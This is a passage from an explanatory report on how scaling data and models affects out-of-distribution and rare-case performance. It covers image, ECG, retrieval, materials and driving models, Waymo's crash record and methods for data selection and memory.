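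This fits the experiments with withheld combinations, where adding more varied pairs helped a lot but adding more images of the same pairs helped little. It also fits the geometric model, where the line appears because the classifier is independent of the direction in which the centres move. A model already trained on data from the shifted source may have learned about that direction, in which case it can lie above the line.

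Miller and colleagues found that pre-training on other data only sometimes has this effect. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images did better on both tests but stayed on the old line. On the wildlife photographs, pre-trained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that networks learn from ImageNet to recognise objects from many viewpoints, which helps with photographs from cameras at new sites but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above.

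Fine-tuning may also remove some of the benefit. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, the accuracies on the two tests were closer together than for fine-tuned networks. A gap remained, so the drop probably comes partly from fitting the quirks of one training set and partly from the new images being harder for current methods.

### When the line breaks down

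In Camelyon17, a model has to detect breast cancer in tissue images, and the OOD test images come from a hospital that is absent from the training set. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals was therefore almost useless for predicting accuracy at the new one.

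Miller and colleagues suspect that OOD scores vary partly because images from the same slide or hospital are similar. When they imitated this similarity in CIFAR-10 by filling a test set with altered copies of a few images, the OOD scores became more variable. Thousands of images from one hospital may therefore be equivalent to far fewer independent images.

How well a line fits the results also depends on the kind of shift. R² was 0.44 when random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, but 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. The geometric model predicts this difference because it predicts a line only when the shift stretches the data equally in every direction.

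In-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy sometimes move in opposite directions. Teney and colleagues reported such cases on real datasets in 2022 and argued that earlier studies had missed them by testing too narrow a selection of models. A study that takes most of its models from ordinary training runs may include none with slightly lower in-distribution accuracy but much higher OOD accuracy. A developer who always keeps the model with the best in-distribution accuracy would also discard these models.

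In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that this reversal can occur when data is noisy and contains nuisance features, which have no bearing on the correct answer. A model can fit a mislabelled example by giving weight to such features. This does little harm while the features keep their usual values, but it can cause many errors when a shift changes them. Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the OOD error for a linear classifier. Their result complicates Feldman's case for memorisation, since fitting every odd or mislabelled example may help on the training distribution but do harm outside it.

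A developer therefore needs to check that the line holds for the specific shift, which normally requires labelled data from the new source. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a possible way to check without those labels, by measuring how often pairs of models agree with each other instead of how accurate they are.

### From accuracy to loss

On logit axes, a straight line with slope s means that the odds of an OOD error are proportional to the odds of an in-distribution error raised to the power s. When errors are rare, odds and error rates are nearly equal, so the line becomes a power law between two error rates. Loss-to-loss laws apply the same idea to excess loss:

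OOD excess loss = K × (in-distribution excess loss)^κ

K sets the overall size of the OOD excess loss, and the transfer exponent κ determines how much of each in-distribution improvement carries over to it. If κ is 1, both excess losses fall by the same proportion, so the ratio of OOD to in-distribution excess loss stays constant. If κ is below 1, the OOD excess loss falls proportionally more slowly, so the ratio rises as models improve. If κ is above 1, the OOD excess loss falls proportionally faster, so the ratio falls.

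The law also implies that if in-distribution excess loss falls as D^(−b), OOD excess loss falls as D^(−κb). With b = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the OOD exponent is 0.15, and halving the OOD excess loss takes about 100 times as much data, compared with about 10 times for the in-distribution excess loss. Both losses have to be measured above their floors, so an error in either floor will distort the estimate of κ.

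The relation also depends on the mixture of training data. In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) switched a language model's training data partway through a run. The relation between its in-distribution loss and its benchmark scores changed abruptly at the switch, because the loss was then measured on a different kind of text. Loss on a fixed set of synthetic texts about the tested subjects had a steadier relation to the scores. A developer who changes the mixture may therefore have to refit κ.

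### Transfer exponents for electrocardiograms

Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, measured κ for models that interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They trained over 120 models with 20,000 to 200 million parameters on up to 2.3 million recordings. The four model types combined two architectures, a ResNet (a convolutional network) and a transformer, with two training methods. In supervised learning, the model learns to predict six diagnoses that experts had labelled. In self-supervised learning, it learns from the recordings alone, for example by filling in hidden heartbeats.

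The out-of-distribution (OOD) tests covered eleven tasks from other collections, including heart rhythms, structural heart disease, admission to intensive care and the patient's sex. The last column below is calculated from the mean κ.

| Model type | Mean κ | Fall in OOD excess loss when in-distribution excess loss halves |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, supervised | 0.128 | 8% |
| ResNet, supervised | 0.133 | 9% |
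| ResNet, self-supervised | 0.270 | 17% |
| Transformer, self-supervised | 0.466 | 28% |

Of the 44 fitted values, 43 are below 1. At the mean value for supervised transformers, the in-distribution excess loss would have to fall more than 200-fold to halve the excess loss on the other tasks. For self-supervised transformers, a 4.4-fold reduction would be enough.

The individual exponents are less reliable than the overall pattern. Eight of them are exactly 0.050, which suggests that the fitting program had a lower limit there and that the true values could be smaller. The study's headline result, that self-supervised training improves transfer by up to 7.6 times, comes from dividing by one of these eight values. The only exponent above 1 is 1.628, for self-supervised transformers on a task about the shape of the ECG wave. Without it, the mean for that model type drops from 0.466 to 0.350.

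The two training methods are also less directly comparable than they look in the table, because each model's in-distribution loss appears to come from its own training task. Halving the loss on hidden heartbeats is not equivalent to halving the loss on diagnoses. A higher κ doesn't guarantee a lower OOD loss either. Supervised ResNets had low exponents but the best absolute performance on many of the rhythm and diagnosis tasks.

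The tests were also easier than applying an unchanged model at a new hospital. For each new task, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples from the new collection, using the frozen model's internal representation as input, so they measured how useful the learned features were on new data.

### Where scale helped little or did harm

The benefit of more recordings varied greatly between tasks. For supervised ResNets, going from the smallest training sets to the largest cut the loss from 0.33 to 0.13 on a set of heart-rhythm diagnoses that overlap heavily with the six in the training data. On structural heart disease, which doctors normally diagnose with ultrasound, the loss fell only from 0.235 to 0.225. These are total losses, and part of the loss on structural heart disease may be irreducible because an ECG contains limited information about the heart's structure.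 For supervised transformers predicting death within a year or less, the data exponent was 0.011, so ten times the recordings would reduce the excess loss by about 2.5%.

Larger models sometimes did worse. On the task about wave shape, the best loss of the supervised transformers fell from 0.194 to 0.181 as they grew to between one and ten million parameters, then rose to 0.205 above 100 million. Supervised ResNets followed the same pattern. Li and colleagues report positive scaling exponents for every OOD task, but a power law with a positive exponent can't represent a loss that falls and then rises. The exceptional κ of 1.628 came from this same task, so the reversal is another reason to doubt that value.

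### More data for search engines

A study of search engines appears to support the opposite conclusion. In dense retrieval, a network turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and ranks the documents by how well their lists match the query's. In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on 30,000 to 480,000 pairs of queries and relevant passages from web search, then tested them on further web searches and 18 other English datasets. They concluded that more data improved OOD performance more than ordinary performance, while larger models mainly improved ordinary performance. They suggest that a larger dataset contains more varied examples, which makes the model's decisions more stable.

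Their formula for the joint effect of model size and data allows a check. It combines the OOD tests with adversarial ones, in which an attacker swaps words for synonyms to push a document up the ranking. For a network with 82 million parameters, it gives these losses above the floor:

| Test | 30,000 pairs | 480,000 pairs | Absolute fall | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary searches | 0.115 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 51% |
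| OOD and adversarial | 0.449 | 0.354 | 0.094 | 21% |

More data reduces the OOD and adversarial loss by a larger amount than it reduces the in-distribution loss, but by a much smaller proportion, so the relative error rises from about 3.9 to 6.3. Under the loss-to-loss law, these figures correspond to a κ of about 0.33. This lies between the two self-supervised averages in the ECG study, so the two studies' results agree more closely than their conclusions do.

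We can't tell from this calculation how OOD loss alone changes, because half of the combined measure comes from adversarial tests. The networks were also based on language models pretrained on a large amount of general text. Much of the supposedly unfamiliar material was new only relative to the web-search examples, so fine-tuning on more of those examples may have helped the networks use what they had already learned in pretraining.

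### Unfamiliar materials that are familiar after all

A test can be OOD by a reasonable definition and still require only interpolation between training examples. Kangming Li and colleagues examined this in materials science, where researchers train models to predict a compound's properties, such as its stability, from its composition and structure. They built more than 700 OOD tasks by withholding, for example, every compound containing a particular element or every crystal with a particular type of symmetry.

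Most of these tasks were easy. Even relatively simple models based on decision trees often predicted well for compounds with an element that was absent from the training data. The researchers examined how the models represented the compounds and found that most of the test compounds lay in regions that the training data covered well. An unseen element may behave much like its neighbours in the periodic table, so a compound that contains it can still be close to many training compounds.

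The tasks on which models did badly contained mainly compounds outside the region covered by the training data. For these compounds, more data or longer training helped only slightly and sometimes made predictions worse. Coverage theory predicts this for inputs outside the support of the data.

An average over all 700 tasks would hide the difference between the few difficult tasks and the rest. Performance improves with scale on most tasks, so someone who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that more data solves OOD generalisation in materials science. The difficult tasks are probably more relevant to a chemist searching for a new kind of material.

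### Overlap with web-scale training data

The same doubt applies to image models trained on the web. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. These are unfamiliar to a model trained only on ImageNet's photographs, but the web is full of paintings and drawings. Among models with extra training data, Taori and colleagues found an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R but at most 2.1 points on ImageNet-V2. Extra data seems to have helped most where it probably included images in the same style as the test images.

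In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP's OOD accuracy comes from training images that closely match the test images. They removed captioned web images from LAION that were too similar to images in the usual OOD tests, so that the rest were no more similar to the tests than ImageNet's training set is. CLIP models trained on the reduced collection lost accuracy on some tests, but their overall performance stayed high. Close matches therefore can't account for most of CLIP's OOD accuracy. Similarly, the frequency trend that Udandarao and colleagues found persisted after similar images were removed.

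In a later study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed entire styles instead of close matches. They built two subsets of LAION, one with only natural photographs and one with only renditions, and trained CLIP models on each. This time, much of the OOD performance disappeared. A model trained only on photographs was considerably worse at recognising renditions than one whose training data included them.

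The two results are compatible because a training set can lose every close match to a particular sketch of a dog and still contain thousands of other sketches and many photographs of dogs. A model can combine what it learned from the sketches and the photographs, which takes more than copying but is easier than handling a style it has never seen. People who use CLIP on drawings benefit from the improvement whatever its source. The improvement is much weaker evidence of how CLIP would perform on images from a new medical scanner, which even a very large web crawl may not contain.

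## Self-driving: the rare cases that decide safety

A driving model can create its own unfamiliar inputs, whereas image and ECG models receive them when someone changes the camera, the hospital or the task. If the driving model steers slightly wrong, the car reaches a position that human drivers rarely get into, so the training recordings contain few examples of how to recover. More recordings of good driving add few such examples, so average prediction error may keep falling while the car still drives off the road.

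### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Many driving models learn by imitation, training on recordings of human driving to predict what the driver did next. An open-loop test gives the model a recorded scene and measures how far its predicted path is from the path the human took. The next scene also comes from the recording, regardless of what the model predicted. In a closed-loop test, the model controls the car, usually in a simulator, so each new input depends on what the model has just done.

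Small errors add up only in closed-loop tests, because an open-loop test puts the car back on the human's path at each new scene. A car whose heading is off by one degree drifts about 1.7 metres sideways over 100 metres, enough to leave its lane. Open-loop error also measures only distance from the human's path, so half a metre towards an empty lane counts the same as half a metre towards a cyclist.

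### Lane keeping, turns and lane changes

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA measured open-loop error with training sets that doubled in size from 16 to 8,192 hours. Their basic network receives one front-camera image, the car's current motion and the next planned manoeuvre, and predicts the car's path for the next three seconds. Open-loop error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions at the end of that time. The last two columns below were calculated from their fitted curves.

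| Manoeuvre | Share of data | Error at 8,192 hours | Fall in error since 16 hours | Error relative to lane keeping, 16 and 8,192 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.88 m | 42% | 1 and 1 |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.73 m | 41% | 1.9 and 2.0 |
| Lane changing | 3% | 1.54 m | 30% | 1.5 and 1.8 |

Lane changing, the rarest of the three maneuvers, improved least and fell further behind. The data exponent for its excess error is 0.35, compared with 0.41 for lane keeping. The published exponent for turning, 0.11, comes from a different formula, so it can't be compared with these two. Turning is almost as rare as lane changing but kept pace with lane keeping, so rarity alone doesn't explain the differences. Missing information explains some of them. When Naumann and colleagues added cameras facing left and right, error on turns and lane changes fell by 4–5%, while error on lane keeping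 hardly changed.

They also estimated how much more driving the basic model would need to improve on its overall error at 8,192 hours.

| Further improvement | Additional driving data |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours |
| 3% | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | about 273,000 hours |

The amount of data needed rises so steeply because the fitted error floor is just under 7% below the error already reached. A 5% improvement would remove about three quarters of the remaining error above that floor, and under the formula no amount of data would produce a 7% improvement.

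This floor is partly due to the model's limited capacity. When Naumann and colleagues enlarged the network from 18.4 to 31.5 million parameters, it matched the smaller network's best error with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less than the smaller network needed. The reduction was largest for lane changing, at 78%. In the planted-task experiments, too, a larger network helped most with tasks that a small one lacked the capacity to learn.

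The forecasts also tend to underestimate how much data a model of fixed size needs. A curve fitted to training sets of up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192. For turns, it predicted 2,789 hours. The estimate of 273,000 hours may therefore be too low for the small network and far too high for a developer who can use a larger one.

None of these manoeuvres is rare in the sense that matters most for safety. Even lane changes take up about 250 of the 8,192 hours. Naumann and colleagues left unusual situations out of the study because finding them would have required separate definitions and labels.

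### Why closed-loop results disagree

The open-loop gains did not carry over to the simulator. Naumann and colleagues tested their models on two highway scenarios with little traffic and measured how far the car drove before it left the road. This distance grew with the training set up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around one kilometre. At 100 km/h, that is a failure about every 36 seconds. Neither altered training images nor a larger planning component removed the plateau.

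Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, reached a more hopeful result at the robotaxi company Waymo. They trained 84 models, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. In their fits, ten times the computation is best used to train a model about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples. With the same amount of training computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. They suggest that driving models may need relatively more data because less common kinds of driving are hard to capture.

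For the closed-loop test, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly trained the models to follow a given route, then let them drive through 30-second simulated scenes selected for "interestingness and diversity". A scene counted as a failure if the car collided or if its progress along the route was much greater or much less than the human driver's. The number of failures fell roughly as a power law in training computation, towards a fitted floor. The training budgets spanned little more than two orders of magnitude, and Baniodeh and colleagues caution that this range is too narrow to establish a power law.

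They attribute the conflict with earlier work to comparisons between models of different designs, which mix the effect of scale with many others. This can't explain the NVIDIA result, because Naumann's team also kept the basic design fixed and varied the data.

Two other studies help narrow the explanation. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration that included the carmaker Li Auto, describes models trained on up to 30,000 hours of recordings. Open-loop error fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.188 and no floor in the fit, but the gains in simulated safety slowed much earlier. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies an imitation model trained on short scenes from a public Waymo dataset.

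| Study | Main input | Closed-loop scenes | Effect of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naumann and colleagues | Camera images | Two quiet highway scenarios | Stalls after 256 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues | Camera images and laser scans | 100 reconstructed real scenes | Safety gains slow between about 1,500 and 5,000 hours |
| Jeon and colleagues | Positions of vehicles and a map | Unseen recorded scenes | Flattens after about 50 hours |
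| Baniodeh and colleagues | Positions of road users, a map and traffic lights | Scenes selected as interesting and diverse | Failures fall throughout the range |

Simulated images may explain part of the NVIDIA plateau, because they never look exactly like real ones. Baniodeh's models avoid this problem by using positions that other software has extracted from sensor data. But Jeon's imitation model also received positions, and it levelled off sooner than any of the others.

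The amount of data and the size of the model may matter more. Baniodeh's team had about 55 times as many hours of data as Naumann's and increased model size along with the data. Their method of choosing an action probably helped too. NVIDIA's network predicts a single path without using earlier images. The Waymo model receives five seconds of history and generates 128 possible plans. It follows one that is close to the others and makes good progress, then plans again a tenth of a second later. An occasional bad prediction is therefore less likely to affect how the car drives.

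The two tests also measure different things. A car that stays on the road but drives more hesitantly than the human can fail the Waymo test and pass the NVIDIA one. Baniodeh and colleagues add up all three kinds of failure, so part of the decline could come from models matching the human's pace better, and collisions could have changed less. They also adjusted each model's assertiveness on the same scenes they used to count failures, which may make the results look slightly better than they should. Testing on interesting scenes is more relevant to unusual situations than testing on an empty highway, but a drop in total failures doesn't show whether the rarest scenes improved as fast as the rest.

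Jeon and colleagues provide evidence that the training method matters. Besides the imitation model, they trained one by reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in a simulator, is rewarded or penalized for the results, and so experiences its own mistakes. With at most 10,000 scenes, it had far fewer collisions and left the road less often than the imitation model did with many more scenes. The plateau in imitation learning is therefore probably due in part to a lack of examples of recovering from mistakes, which more recordings of competent human driving add only slowly.

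They also tested what the models had learned about other vehicles by training simple classifiers to predict a nearby vehicle's future position from a model's internal values. With more data, the imitation model got better at ignoring distant vehicles. In the runs that ended in a collision, however, the signal for the other vehicle became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the collision. With no other vehicles present, both models left the road more often, although the task should have been easier. The models had apparently learned to use traffic as a cue for where to drive, which works in most recorded scenes.

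### Targeted and random collection

If more of the same driving data helps little, a developer can look for situations the model handles badly. Zheng and colleagues sorted their recordings into 23 scenario types and picked two with high error, exiting onto a side road and joining a main road or highway. They added examples of both while keeping the training set at 2 million recordings.

| Scenario | Examples in training set | Fall in open-loop error |
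|---|---|---|
| Leaving for a side road | 4,972 to 7,218 | 9.7% |
| Leaving for a side road | 4,972 to 21,836 | 32.9% |
| Joining a main road | 643 to 1,485 | 16.9% |
| Joining a main road | 643 to 2,569 | 22.8% |

These figures correspond to exponents of about 0.27 and 0.20 in the number of relevant examples, not much above the 0.188 for the whole dataset. Targeting is efficient mainly because the developer multiplies the small number of relevant examples rather than the whole dataset. If the first scenario improved at the average rate under random collection, a 32.9% reduction would take a dataset about 8.3 times as large, or nearly 15 million more recordings, compared with about 17,000 under targeted collection.

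Zheng and colleagues conclude that adding targeted data is more efficient than adding data indiscriminately, but they didn't train a comparison model on extra random data for these scenarios. The estimate of 15 million therefore depends on the assumption that both scenarios follow the average curve. The result also fits Mobileye's signal-to-noise argument that models learn a rare case faster when it makes up a larger share of the data.

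Needing less training data does not necessarily reduce the driving required to collect it. About one in 3,100 recordings showed a car joining a main road, so finding 1,900 more by chance would mean searching through roughly 6 million recordings. A company can avoid this search if it can send cars to the right junctions, but it can't know where to send them to record a mattress falling off a lorry.

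In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues withheld two scenario types from training: passing an obstacle on a highway and waiting in a queue to turn. When trained on 50,000 recordings of other scenarios, the model had higher error on these two than on similar familiar ones. Training on 2 million recordings closed most of the gap, and error on the highway obstacles was even lower than on the familiar scenarios. The model had seen fast driving and slow manoeuvres around obstacles separately, so the experiment tested new combinations of familiar parts. The result is encouraging for random collection, which adds variety along with volume, but it again comes only from open-loop tests.

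### Crash rates on public roads

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough without a human driver to provide useful crash statistics. Waymo reports 271.3 million such miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. This reduction is very large, even allowing for the uncertainty in such a small count. Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with any injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected, but the reduction varied a good deal by type of crash.

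| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The record also seems to be improving. An earlier calculation on the same page uses 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The rate for the full 271.3 million miles is 0.29, which implies about 0.23 for the miles since then. This decline isn't a data exponent, because the software, the cars and the mix of cities all changed too.

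An independent study supports the main finding but reports a smaller reduction in crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counts only crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police, and finds a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The difference ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% for human drivers.

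Both comparisons use the average for all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so they don't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver. They also give little evidence of how much training data contributes, because the crash rate reflects the combined effect of that data and the cars' laser scanners, radar, detailed maps and help from remote staff.

### School buses and construction sites

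American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. These encounters make up a tiny share of driving time, but an error could kill a child. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed stopped buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) describes a software fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles to make the change official.

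Violations continued after the recall, and by late January 2026 the district had counted 23 in total (Education Week, 2026). One of the later cases had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the incident on 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out.

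The 23 violations should not all be treated as failures of learning from sparse data. In the January case, the car stopped and asked for help, and a human gave the wrong answer. For the earlier ones, "software fault" could mean a fault in a trained network or in a hand-written rule. The episode shows how hard it is to confirm that a company has fixed a rare failure. Waymo's comparison with human drivers depends on the number of violations per stopped bus, so a count of violations alone can't confirm or refute it. Human drivers are also an imperfect standard, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January.

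Crash statistics don't include an incident like this one, because nobody was hit. They also didn't show a problem on freeways. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data*, an article on Phoenix crash rates, reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve driving around construction sites. Federal data listed no Waymo incident in Phoenix related to freeway construction, but the company considered the weakness serious enough to stop the service.

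### What a fleet average can hide

A fleet's crash rate is better evidence about rare situations than average prediction error is, because the cars meet unusual events at their natural frequency and each event counts according to the harm it causes. Waymo's total injury crashes are 82% below the human figure, so we can conclude, even without a list of the rare situations, that any harm from handling them badly does not outweigh the cars' advantage in ordinary traffic.

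But the average can't show that the cars are safe in any particular rare situation. Suppose a situation comes up once in a million miles and leads to an injury crash one time in 1,000 with a human driver and one time in 20 with a driverless car. In 271 million miles, the fleet would encounter it about 271 times and have about 14 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 0.3. The cars would be 50 times as dangerous as people in that situation, yet removing the flaw would raise the overall reduction in injury crashes only from 82% to between 83% and 84%.

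Splitting the data by situation can leave too few crashes to draw conclusions from. For head-on collisions with an airbag deployment, Waymo had 9 where human drivers would have had 13, and the difference is not statistically significant. Showing that a car is safe in a much rarer situation can take more miles than any fleet has driven.

A flaw in shared software can also affect every car in the fleet at once. Human drivers have different habits, so their mistakes in an unusual situation are less likely to coincide. If the situation suddenly becomes common, for example because a storm closes roads or knocks out traffic lights, a fleet could have many failures within hours despite an excellent record over the previous year.

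The crash rate also applies only to the conditions in which the cars have driven. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and covers cities with hardly any snow, so it provides little direct evidence about driving on freeways or in snow.

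## Methods that reduce rare-case errors without proportionally more data

Collecting more data from the same source is a slow way to improve on rare cases, and for language models the supply of text is running low. A robotaxi company can get more driving data by putting more cars on the road, but language model developers depend mostly on text that people have already written, and the largest training sets may already contain much of what is public. Developers therefore also try to get more out of the data they have.

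### The remaining supply of text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the public, human-written text good enough for training is worth about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, expects language models to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032. The estimate includes the benefit of repeated training on the same text, which multiplies the stock by two to five, so the central figure implies 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens.

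According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole*, leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. On the central estimate, a developer with 30 trillion distinct tokens could increase that at most fivefold. With a data exponent between 0.28 and 0.37, a fivefold increase would reduce the penalty for finite data by 36% to 45%, and a fact that now appears on ten pages would appear on about fifty.

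New crawls of the web collect new text from language models as well as from people. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, and that the share is growing faster each year. Such a page is unlikely to state a rare fact that models haven't learned, unless someone gave the model a source to work from.

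Training on the same text again helps up to a point. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla formula treats a repeated token like a fresh one. The formula in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* instead uses an effective token count that levels off as repeats accumulate, but it still predicts too low a loss when text is repeated many times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of 300-million-parameter models trained repeatedly on 200 million tokens fell at first, then rose because of overfitting. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* had left out most runs of this kind when fitting its formula.

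*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that the cost of repeating, compared with fresh data at equal computation, depends on

(R − 1) × N/U

where R is the number of passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, each extra pass adds 0.05 to this quantity. In the experiment with 200 million tokens, each pass added 1.5. Larger models therefore tolerate fewer repeats of the same text.

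Repeating training examples can strengthen a fact that the model has seen too few times, but it doesn't reduce the missing mass in Hutter's model, which is the total probability of cases absent from the training data. The missing mass depends only on the number of distinct examples.

### Storing rare facts outside the main network

A model with a search tool needs only one document that states a fact and doesn't have to store the fact in its parameters. This would explain why retrieval helped most on the rarest questions in Kandpal et al.'s experiments.

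Coverage theory gives a rough estimate of how much retrieval can help. Suppose a learner needs to see a fact 100 times, and retrieval reduces this to once. Zou and colleagues proved that the number of sightings needed doesn't affect the data exponent, so the error falls by a constant factor, which is about ten for z = 2. This gain requires that some document contain the fact and that the search find that document.

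In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2026) stored rare facts inside the model. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by content into a four-level hierarchy, with 16 clusters at the top level and each cluster divided into 16 smaller ones at the next. Each cluster has its own block of parameters, and together the blocks form a memory bank. For each text, the model finds the matching cluster at every level and adds the corresponding blocks to its feed-forward layers, where transformers seem to store most of their facts. A small "anchor" network processes every text, while the unused blocks stay in slower storage.

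Training updates only the anchor and the active blocks, so football reports rarely update a chemistry block. A second-level block is active 1/256 as often as the anchor. This should reduce the overwriting that Huang and colleagues observed in narrow networks.

| Test | Regular model | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Specific knowledge, 160 million parameters | 34.1% | 40.3% |
| Specific knowledge, 410 million parameters | 40.9% | 45.9% |
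| Atomic numbers of the rarest elements, 1.4 billion parameters | 17% | 83% |

The memory added only about 10% to the parameters in use. With it, the smallest model nearly matched a regular model more than twice its size. Training the 160-million-parameter model with a bank of 4.6 billion parameters took less than 1.7 times the computation of training the model alone.

The improvement on the elements is large, but the group contained only about 24 of them, so it amounts to a rise from roughly four correct answers to twenty. The elements are also less obscure than most rare facts, because even the rarest appear in every periodic table.

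Pouransari and colleagues attribute the gains to less forgetting, but the bank also gives the small model nearly 30 times as many parameters in total. In a bank of fixed size, large blocks for broad topics worked better than small blocks for narrow ones, so isolating rare material is probably not the whole explanation. However, the larger blocks also gave the model more parameters to use on each text.

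If interference from common examples makes the data requirement grow as 1/p², as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue, separate memories might bring it back to 1/p, which would double the data exponent. Testing this would require training sets of several sizes. The method is also meant to improve knowledge, and Pouransari and colleagues leave improvements in reasoning to future work.

### Choosing what to train on

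A developer can also change how often the model meets rare examples. Suppose that test inputs follow a Zipf distribution with exponent z, but the developer selects training examples so that their frequency falls only as i^(−y), with y smaller than z. A memorising learner then knows the items up to a rank proportional to n^(1/y), and its error is

E(n) ∝ n^(−(z−1)/y)

For z = 2 and y = 1.5, the exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.67, so halving the error takes 2.8 times as many training examples instead of 4 times as many.

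The gain applies only to the examples used. Leaving constant factors aside, a million selected examples would cover items up to rank 10,000 instead of rank 1,000. But an item at rank 10,000 occurs about once in 100 million ordinary examples, so the developer needs a pool of that size to select from. Measured against the size of the pool, the exponent is still 0.5. Selection reduces computation and labelling, but it can't supply examples that the original collection lacked.

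Sorscher and colleagues made this idea prominent in 2022. They showed in theory that, if the examples are ranked well enough, error can fall faster than a power law in the number kept, and they observed such declines in image classifiers. It was best to keep hard examples when data were plentiful and easy ones when data were scarce. Pruning by their rankings tended to worsen class imbalance, so they had to add a rule that protected the smaller classes.

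*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing between whole domains of data, such as legal texts and program code. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data. The method estimates it as the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. Repetitive text scores low because the loss drops almost at once, and random noise scores low because the loss never drops. During training, the method fits a scaling law to each domain and draws more text from the domains with the largest expected gain.

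The improvements were small. A model with 1.3 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 43.3% on ten benchmarks, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier selection method and 42.2% without selection. For a model with 124 million parameters, the corresponding figures were 39.5%, 39.4% and 38.7%. One piece of evidence that epiplexity itself predicts performance on new tasks is a correlation of 0.88, but this correlation comes from only five domains.

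These averages don't show what happened to rare cases, which the formula may underweight. If a domain benefits only from its own text, its expected gain is its data exponent times its excess loss. A domain with an exponent of 0.1 then needs three times the excess loss of a domain with an exponent of 0.3 to receive the same weight. The method therefore favours material that the model learns quickly, which may not include the sparse regions where it improves most slowly.

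Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, gave an AI agent 11,000 GPU hours to find a better data mixture for a model that processes images and text. The model's average score rose from 58.8% to 62.8% with the same amount of training. This is a larger gain than Su's team found, but it is again an average, so it doesn't show whether rare-case errors fell.

Developers who know which group is weak can oversample it, as Zheng's team did with two driving scenarios. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, ten times as many examples of a group reduce its own-data term by 66% if the exponent is 0.47, as for the animal pictures, but by only 16% if it is 0.074, as for the history reviews. The percentage is the same at any dataset size, so oversampling by a fixed factor changes the constant but not the exponent.

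### Generating rare examples

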